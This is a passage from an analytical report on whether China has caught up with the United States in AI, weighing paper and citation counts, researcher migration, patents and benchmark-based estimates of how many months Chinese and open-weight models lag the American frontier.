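| Share of citations | 20.6% | 19.5% | 12.6% |

The countries' shares of papers are less reliable than they look because OpenAlex had no country for 39% of the papers. That proportion jumped in 2024, the same year the American share fell by three percentage points, so part of the American decline may be due to missing data. Excluding the papers without a country would raise China's share to about 29% and the American share to 12%. China would probably still lead if the data were complete, because the United States could draw level only if its share of the missing papers exceeded China's by more than 25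 percentage points.

Dividing the share of citations by the share of papers gives a rough measure of influence per paper. By this measure, the average American or European paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. China leads in total citations because it publishes more papers.

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. The United States had authors on 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. The leading European countries in 2024 were the United Kingdom with nine, Germany with eight and Switzerland with seven. The 2024 figures add up to more than 100 because a paper with authors from several countries counts once for each of them.

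The American lead of five papers depends on treating Hong Kong, which had 15, as separate from China. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank briefing, combines their figures. If at least six of Hong Kong's papers had no author in mainland China, the combined total would be higher than the American one. Stanford HAI also assigns each organization to the country of its headquarters, so a paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing can count as American. With margins this small, it is fairest to treat China and the United States as about level in 2024.

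Sudden changes in such counts deserve suspicion. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, a newsletter's summary of the AI Index, reports that China overtook the United States in papers on "responsible AI" at major conferences in 2025, by 812 to 394. The United States had led by 788 to 322 in 2024. CIW calls this a structural shift in Chinese research, but a change in which conferences or papers were counted seems at least as plausible, because American researchers are unlikely to have halved their output in a year.

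### ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker

ASPI's *Critical Technology Tracker* compares countries in 74 technologies that governments consider important. ASPI staff write a separate Web of Science search for each technology. They keep the 10% of papers with the most citations, comparing only papers of similar age, and calculate each country's share of these papers over five years.

Eight of the technologies come under AI in ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025):

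- advanced data analytics
- advanced chip design and fabrication
- adversarial AI, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them
- AI algorithms and hardware accelerators
- computer vision
- generative AI
- machine learning
- natural language processing

These categories overlap a good deal. A paper on a new chatbot could belong to machine learning, generative AI and natural language processing, so leads in all three are not independent findings.

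ASPI's latest results, for 2021 to 2025, put China first in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in its online magazine, The Strategist. One of the three it gained was natural language processing, where the United States had been narrowly ahead. The European Union, counted as a single country, led in three technologies, down from four. Between 2003 and 2007, China led in only three of 64 technologies, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*.

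Counting the technologies in which a country leads can exaggerate small changes, since a country whose share of the top papers in a technology rises from 29% to 31% may take the lead. ASPI therefore also rates how concentrated each field is. It rates the "technology monopoly risk" as high if the leading country publishes more than three times as many top papers as its closest rival and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. Four AI fields met both conditions in the latest edition: computer vision, generative AI, machine learning and advanced data analytics.

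That is strong evidence of a large Chinese lead in published research, but "monopoly" is a misleading word for it because anyone can read a published paper. ASPI worries that expertise concentrated in one country will later give it control of the technology, and paper counts can't show whether that will happen. A researcher quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a repost of a *Nature* news article, gives the example of aircraft engines. China ranks first in research on them, but the researcher warns that many influential papers don't necessarily bring engineering skill or commercial success. ASPI says in The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) that its results measure research performance, not a country's overall strength.

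### The Nature Index

The Nature Index counts papers published in a selected group of respected journals, regardless of how often they are cited. Osmonbekov reports that Zhejiang University took first place from Harvard in the 2026 ranking of universities. Nine of the top ten were Chinese, whereas eight had been American five years earlier.

The ranking covers all of science, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. It also compares institutions, which favors large ones. A country that concentrates its research in a few huge universities will fill more of the top ten than one that spreads the same research over many. The speed of the change is still striking, and size alone doesn't explain it, since China's universities didn't become nine times as large in five years.

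### A forecast from 2019

Min and colleagues' study shows where China stood before these results. It compared papers written only in China with papers written only in the United States, using data from the previous two decades. China already published more AI papers, but the American ones did better on measures of quality, such as citations and acceptance at top conferences. Papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers received more citations than either country's own.

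They also measured how closely Chinese research topics followed American ones. The time lag disappeared in 2018, which they interpreted as a sign that China had stopped imitating and might be on an independent path. The missing lag is weak evidence of that, because by 2018 researchers everywhere were working on deep learning and reading the same papers as soon as they appeared online.

In March 2019, Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, predicted from past trends that China would overtake the United States in the most cited half of AI papers that year, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. According to Min and colleagues, a 2021 update by Yang and Etzioni brought the date for the top 1% forward from 2025 to 2023.

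The prediction for the top 10% was broadly right. In ASPI's figures for 2020 to 2024, China led by more than three to one in computer vision and generative AI. It moved ahead in natural language processing only in the figures for 2021 to 2025.

The prediction for the top 1% is harder to check. The closest evidence is Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most cited AI papers from each year, which includes only about one AI paper in 2,600. The United States led China by 50 papers to 34 in 2023, so the date predicted in the 2021 update was too early for this group. But the American lead shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024. At that pace it would disappear among papers from 2025, the year in the original forecast. This extrapolation is fragile because a few exceptional research groups can produce many of the most cited papers, and the list changes as citations accumulate.

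### Do Chinese papers get too many citations from China?

Home bias is the tendency of a country's authors to cite their compatriots more than others do. If it is stronger in China than elsewhere, citation counts will exaggerate China's influence. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured it using 3.75 million articles that 461 leading journals published between 2000 and 2021, and about 202 million citations to them. Their formula is

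home bias = (citations from home / all citations received) − (country's papers / world's papers)

Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, which produced only about 15% of the world's papers over the period. The difference of 42.3 percentage points is China's home bias. For the United States, the figures were 37.1% and about 21%, for a home bias of 15.9 points. China's home bias had grown from 28.5 points for articles published in 2000, and it was the largest in 18 of 20 scientific fields.

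Qiu and colleagues then adjusted each country's citations for home bias. China fell from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

A large research community naturally cites itself, and the home bias formula allows for this by subtracting the country's share of papers. If Chinese scientists write 15% of the world's papers and choose their references without regard to nationality, 15% of the citations to Chinese work will come from China, and home bias will be zero.

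The reply is stronger if it is about growth. Most Chinese articles in the sample are recent, so the papers citing them come from years when China's share of world science was well above its average for the period. If that share was 25% when most of the citing papers appeared, the bias would be about 32 points instead of 42. Qiu and colleagues also compared fields and periods separately, which deals with much of this problem. They still found a home bias of about 30 points for China, compared with about three for the average country, and distance and language didn't explain it. Growth can therefore explain only part of the gap.

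Specialization could account for more of the measured bias. The study's fields are as broad as computer science. Researchers who work on surveillance cameras will mostly cite each other, and if many of them are in China, they will cite many Chinese papers without favouring them, which the formula would count as bias.

The adjustment, which gives less weight to Chinese citations, will underrate China if foreigners overlook good Chinese work. In an earlier study of chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) found that Chinese articles received only half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries. After carefully controlling for quality, they still found a shortfall of 28%. China's true rank in those years was probably between second and fourth.

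These findings cast doubt on ASPI's shares, which include citations from a paper's own country, but they can't be used directly to correct the figures for AI, because the study covers all the sciences and leaves out conferences. Suppose a paper needs 20 citations to reach the top 10%. A Chinese paper with eight citations from abroad and 14 from China qualifies, while an American one with 12 from abroad and seven from the US doesn't.

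ASPI's results for other countries suggest that home bias affects its rankings. Qiu and colleagues found the largest home bias after China's in Iran and India, at 23.2 points each. Both countries do surprisingly well in ASPI's tracker. India ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the technologies that China leads, and Iran ranks ahead of the United States in smart materials and biofuels. Real strengths may explain some of these results, but a measure that ranks Iran above the United States in smart materials needs checking against evidence other than citations.

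### When the best laboratories stop publishing

Paper counts miss the research that AI companies don't publish, and companies now withhold more than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Part of the drop may be due to joint work with universities, which Stanford HAI counts separately.

Over the same period, companies came to dominate AI model development. In 2025, they produced 87 of the 95 models on a hand-compiled list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, and universities produced one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of some of their largest models. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 models.

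This secrecy probably makes the United States look weaker in counts of papers than it is. In the list of notable models, the United States leads China by 50 to 30, and Europe has two. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web page about the same survey, gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio. Epoch AI's staff use judgement in choosing the models, partly for their historical importance and citations, and they may know American models better. Still, China couldn't lead by three to one in papers in several branches of AI and trail in notable models unless much of what goes into the models is missing from papers.

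### Counting researchers by country

Companies that stop publishing still need researchers, so analysts also compare countries by the people they train and employ. Data on nationality is rarely available, so analysts use education and employment instead. ASPI's *Where is the research talent training and working?* records where researchers took their first degree, did postgraduate training and work now. Someone who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google counts as Chinese by first degree and American by the other two measures. A count by first degree measures a country's schools and undergraduate teaching, while a count by workplace shows which country benefits from researchers' skills today.

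ASPI found that the United States employed the largest share of researchers who wrote the top 1% and the top 10% of papers from 2020 to 2024, across all the technologies it tracks. China and the EU were close together in second place. This is hard to reconcile with ASPI's finding that China published the most top-10% papers in 66 of the 74 technologies. One possible explanation is that ASPI traces careers through ORCID, where researchers maintain their own profiles. If Chinese researchers fill in their profiles less often, the talent figures will undercount them.

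Stanford HAI's talent figures leave out China, so they can't support its conclusion that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The figures come from Zeki, a company that has identified 658,000 leading AI researchers and developers in 21 countries. The United States has 220,520 of them, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520.

### The 89% fall in migration to the United States

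Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The press repeated the figure widely, for example in Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026). The figure appears not to measure arrivals alone, because Stanford HAI's chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), averaged over 12 months. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26 in 2025.

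Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals change little. If 1,000 people arrive and 764 leave, the net flow is 236. If arrivals then fall 10% to 900 and departures rise to 874, the net flow is 26, a drop of 89%. The fall could therefore be due as much to Americans and foreigners leaving the country as to foreigners staying away.

The drop in the last year is the least certain part. Zeki assumes that people still live in the last place listed on their career profiles, so anyone who moved in late 2025 and hasn't updated their profile still counts in the old country. This pushes the latest figures towards zero for every country. Canada, Germany and India all had net outflows in 2025, so the United States was still doing better than most. The decline since 2022 is probably real, but the data don't show whether China gained from it.

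### DeepSeek's authors

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which surprised many Americans by competing with a leading OpenAI model. In April 2025, the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, and Stanford HAI published a study of the people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. Rogelberg reports that nearly all of them had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of these had returned to China. The study describes this as a "one-way knowledge transfer" in China's favour.

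These findings are good evidence that Chinese universities can train researchers capable of near-frontier work, but poor evidence about which way knowledge flows, because the sample includes only people who wrote papers for DeepSeek. It excludes, for example, any Chinese graduate who took a doctorate in California and stayed to work for OpenAI. A similar study of an American laboratory would miss everyone who went home, and could just as easily suggest a transfer in America's favour. Min and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI scientists' careers, which found that more had left China than had moved there.

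### Inventors with American experience

Lerner and colleagues studied whether China's progress depended on people who had learned their skills in the United States. They found that fewer than one in ten Chinese critical-technology patents involve an inventor with American work experience. This finding is based on a much larger group than DeepSeek's authors.

The researchers matched inventors' names to career profiles from Revelio Labs, a company that collects them from LinkedIn and other sites. Since many people in China don't use LinkedIn, Revelio added profiles from Maimai, a Chinese equivalent, and records from the business database TianYanCha. They searched in both languages and found about 22,000 people who had moved from large, innovative American companies to Chinese organizations. These moves became more common in the early 2010s and fell sharply late in the decade.

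In a narrower test, inventors who had worked at any of 500 such American companies appeared on only 1.4% of Chinese critical-technology patents. The share was the same for breakthrough patents, defined here as the top tenth by textual importance, as for the rest, so returning employees weren't concentrated on the most important patents.

Chinese organizations that hired such people between 2008 and 2013 later produced more breakthrough patents. After 2013, the association became much weaker. Even in the earlier period, the new employees may not have been responsible for the additional patents, because an organization that recruits abroad is probably also spending more on research. Lerner and colleagues found that the new employees had very little effect on their coworkers.

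The matching could miss people because profiles were available for 65.4% of critical-technology patents, 77.3% of breakthrough AI patents and 47.6% of breakthrough patents in microelectronics. People with a reason to hide their American experience may also leave it out of their profiles or have no profile. Lerner and colleagues quote a report that specialists in light sources, a key part of chipmaking machines, had filed dozens of Chinese patents under aliases.

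These gaps would have to be extreme to overturn the result. If the 35% of critical-technology patents without a profile contribute nothing to the 1.4%, about a quarter of them would need an inventor from one of the 500 companies for the true figure to be 10%. That is hard to believe for critical technologies as a whole, though less so for chips, where coverage is worst and secrecy matters most.

The low figure is also compatible with the much higher one for DeepSeek. The Hoover Institution counted people who had studied in the United States, while Lerner and colleagues' figures cover work experience, so a student who returned to China straight after a doctorate would appear only in the first count. DeepSeek is an elite company, and its staff may have had more chances to study abroad than the average inventor.

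China may still have drawn on American knowledge to develop these technologies, despite the low figure. Lerner and colleagues mention public disclosures, corporate ties and cyber-espionage as other ways that knowledge could have reached China, and they point to the growth of China's own research. But their evidence counts against the belief that China's advance depends mainly on hiring people away from American companies.

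## Turning model test scores into months behind

Counts of papers and patents miss much of what AI companies do, but outsiders can test the models they sell. Analysts run American and Chinese models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and work out how long ago the best American model was as good as today's best Chinese model. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about eight, even for the same model.

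### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. When a benchmark is new, every model may fail most of its tasks, and a year or two later the best may solve nearly all of them. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, therefore divides recent history into eras with different benchmarks. Epoch AI instead combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles how examiners compare students who sat different exams.

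Suppose model A solves 80% of an easy test and 30% of a hard one. Model B took only the easy test and solved 60%, while model C took only the hard one and solved 50%. B did worse than A, and C did better than A, so C is probably better than B even though they never took the same test.

The index applies this reasoning to all the models and tests at once. In Epoch AI's formula, a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

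expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

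The same progress can look large on one test and small on another because their slopes differ. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

A model gets an index score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. This rule can leave out new models that few people have tested. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, two prominent Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, had no score yet. If a missing model is China's best, its absence makes China's lag look longer than it is.

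A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, so the choice of tests can change the ranking. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index that same month.

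### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model's score on each day since 2023 and counting back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The 14-month lag came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

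The average covers the whole period, including the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, and its data end in December 2025. Epoch AI's more recent figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. In October 2025, it put the best open models three months behind on average, or about seven index points. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or eight points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't, so these figures give a rough update on China's lag.

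Small changes in scores can shift the estimated lag a lot. DeepSeek V3.2 came out in December 2025, and Epoch AI initially scored it 144.6, about two points below OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025. In Epoch AI's data from the following spring, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 146.5 and o3 scored 147.3, close enough to count as equal. The scores changed because Epoch AI re-estimates them as new test results come in.

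The margin of error is wide too. Epoch AI's initial 90% interval for DeepSeek V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2. The bottom of that range matches o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, and the top is slightly above o3. The model could therefore have been ten months behind or less than eight. This noise affects an estimate for one model more than an average over three years, which evens out much of it.

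### Other estimates from 2026

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but it estimates the difficulty of each task instead of each benchmark, and it gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, about the same as GPT-5, while OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

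Artificial Analysis's index gives a very different estimate for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on that index, matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and therefore puts DeepSeek's lag at 2.2 months.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, six months earlier. But the drop from eight months to six may not reflect much improvement in general ability, because GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on all seven of the software, science and mathematics tests that CAISI gave to both. GLM-5.2 did better at cybersecurity, and CAISI's tests no longer included a set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed badly.

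Governments and companies watch cybersecurity especially closely, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 tests of narrow skills, on which GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The seven-month figure comes from "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a similar result for GLM-5.3, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

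Moonshot's Kimi models have improved quickly in this field. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July but did not report a lag in months. On a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target software, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on those 41 tasks, so it was less certain than the scores of other models.

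By December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had found that Moonshot's next model performed comparably to an American one from June on three new and better defended ranges, a lag of four to five months. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla estimated in September that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so it is 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the open models' horizon.

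Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the lag would shrink by 0.4 months a month and disappear in about 11 months. But Kinniment and colleagues have since put the doubling time for the best models at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the lag would instead grow by almost a month a year. Mozilla's figures are therefore better evidence of how far behind open models were in mid-2026 than of whether they were catching up.

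The most recent general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Published | Model | Matches | Tests | Lag |
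|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models | Average since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Nine benchmarks in four fields | 6 months |
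| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (November 2025 and February 2026) | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models | Trend of closed models | METR time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

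The cybersecurity estimates agree fairly well even though they come from different testers, but the estimates of general ability do not. The widest disagreement is over a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the spread therefore comes from differences in how analysts measure the lag, and only a little from changes in China's position during the year.

### Why percentages mislead

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is easier to calculate than a lag but harder to interpret, partly because scores bunch together near the top of a test. Suppose the leader's score on a benchmark rises from 0 to 100% along a logistic curve with a slope of 0.2 a month, and the follower is always seven months behind. The gap is then about 30 percentage points when the leader scores 50%, but about 3 points when the leader scores 99%.

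| Months since the leader passed 50% | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| 12 | 92% | 73% | 19 points |
| 20 | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

Someone looking only at the scores would think the follower had almost caught up, although it is still as many months behind as before. The slope in this example is realistic. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a furniture assembly test on which scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, which implies a slope of about 0.23 a month.

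On one set of 30 mathematics problems in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97%, a difference of one problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro also beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three sets of mathematics problems, although Opus is the stronger model by CAISI's overall measure. Such tests can show that a Chinese model has mastered school-competition mathematics, but once models solve nearly every problem, the tests can't measure how much better another model is.

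Many scales also have no natural zero. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The AI Index divided the American model's 39-point lead by a rating of roughly 1,450. But only differences between Arena ratings are meaningful. If the site subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the ratings would predict the same voting results, but the gap would become almost 9%.

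A win rate is easier to interpret:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

For a difference of 39 points, this gives the American model about 56 of every 100 votes, a modest lead in user preference. The gap could be larger on difficult work, because users can only prefer the better model if their questions are hard enough to reveal a difference.

Epoch AI's index has the same limitation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. This doesn't mean it is 16% more capable than GPT-5, because Epoch AI chose 150 as GPT-5's score. The difference between two scores is more informative than their ratio. In early 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was eight points, which is 40% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released almost 14 months apart.

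### Familiar tests and private ones

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also included tests whose tasks are not public.

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, and the benchmark's own questions may end up in the training data. Both raise the model's score more than they improve its ability at other work. If this happens more with Chinese models than American ones, public tests will make China's lag look shorter than it is.

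CAISI's two software engineering tests fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The contrast remains when the scores are converted into odds, so bunching near the top can't explain it. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times DeepSeek's on the public test and 4.5 times on the private one.

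The two tests also require different skills, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may be worse at rewriting whole programs than at fixing faults in existing ones. It also did badly on one of CAISI's public tests, solving 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Tuning to familiar tests is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from 17 benchmarks. It puts open models eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones, which suggests that public tests understate the lag by about four months. The estimate is rough because it uses only about 110 results and the private benchmarks may test different skills from the public ones.

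The way a tester runs a model can instead make its lag look longer than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would underrate the model. CAISI guarded against this by using developers' recommended settings and checking that it could reproduce some of their published scores. Its estimates are probably a better guide than estimates of a shorter lag to how Chinese models handle unfamiliar work, which is most of what a user would want to know.

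### Models that companies keep back

All these lags depend on when companies released their models. American companies may have finished a model months before its release, and Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier. If American companies wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, China's real lag is two months longer than the lag between releases.

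The delay can be longer than that. Epoch AI lists o3's publication date as December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and its release date as April 16, 2025. Dating the American frontier by announcements rather than releases would have added almost four months to the measured lag of any Chinese model that matched o3. This is an upper estimate, because the version OpenAI released was not identical to the one it had previewed.

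A powerful unreleased model doesn't necessarily make the lag longer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. In CAISI's July tests, it scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2. Counting it widens the level gap, but GLM-5.2's overall lag stays at six months because GPT-5.2 had already reached GLM-5.2's level in December. To correct the lag for private models, an analyst would need to know when an American company first had one as good as GLM-5.2, and companies seldom reveal that.

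Mythos Preview gives one indication of how long an American company can keep an ability to itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. In September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, they reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, UK AISI, and Lee and Barry also found cybersecurity lags of roughly four to seven months.

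Safeguards create a smaller mismatch. CAISI switched off the systems that make American models refuse dangerous requests, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the models' full ability. The results therefore reflect what the American companies have built, but overstate the lead of the public versions in hacking and similar work.

### Open models and Chinese models

Many of the estimates compare open models with closed ones, but the press often reports them as comparisons between China and the United States. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* applied Mozilla's estimate to China. At the end of 2026 the distinction makes little difference, because the best open model is Chinese and Amazon's Ergo is about three months further behind.

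The distinction between open and Chinese models matters more for earlier years. Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release in July 2024, but its developer, Meta, is American. Treating that as a Chinese result would make China's lag in 2024 look too short. This may be one reason why Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for open models in October 2025 but at seven months for Chinese models since 2023, even though it says the two gaps closely resemble each other.

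Leaving out China's closed models could make China look further behind than it is. The omission hardly affected the result in Epoch AI's data for 2025, where Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only as an online service, scored 145.28 and Alibaba's best open model scored 145.26. The effect will be larger if Chinese companies begin to keep their best models closed.

### Release dates

A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Suppose a Chinese company releases a new model every four months, and each one is three months behind on the day it appears. The lag will reach seven months just before the next release and average five months over the whole cycle, so an analyst could honestly report any of the three numbers.

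The date on which the lag is measured can change it considerably. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. The lag had grown to 64 days by November 4, when Moonshot published the weights, and to 93 days by December 3. Raschka's release-day lags for other open models, such as 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, are therefore close to the shortest each model ever had. Epoch AI's average includes every day between releases, which makes it longer.

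American release dates matter as well, because the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 320 in June and the next one scores 340 in September. A Chinese model that scores 320 in December matches the June model, so it is six months behind. If it scores 321 instead, the first American model to have scored that high is the September one, so it is only three months behind. A one-point difference, well within the margin of error, halves the lag.

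A short lag can also hide a widening gap in capability. On September 1, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Yet the lag on release day had fallen from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in this index, so the September and December gaps may not be fully comparable. But a jump at the frontier, such as Claude Fable 5.2, would produce a wider gap with a shorter lag.

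### Comparing models at the same price

Every estimate so far compares the best models regardless of what they cost to run. Many customers care more about what they can get for a given price, and Chinese models do much better on that measure. Mozilla reports that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

CAISI compared costs more carefully for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared the cost of using each model on tasks that both solved, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across all seven. It also scored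 slightly higher overall, at 800 to GPT-5.4 mini's 749.

In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier but about level with the best American model in its price range. A company that needs a model to sort millions of customer emails could reasonably treat the gap as zero. The eight months matter more for finding flaws in well-defended software, where a stronger model may succeed at a task that a weaker one can't do at any price.

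## Chips, money and distillation: whether the gap will last

Past trends in China's lag have predicted its later size poorly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. At that pace, China would have caught up about two months later. Instead, the gap grew to about 9 points by November 2025.

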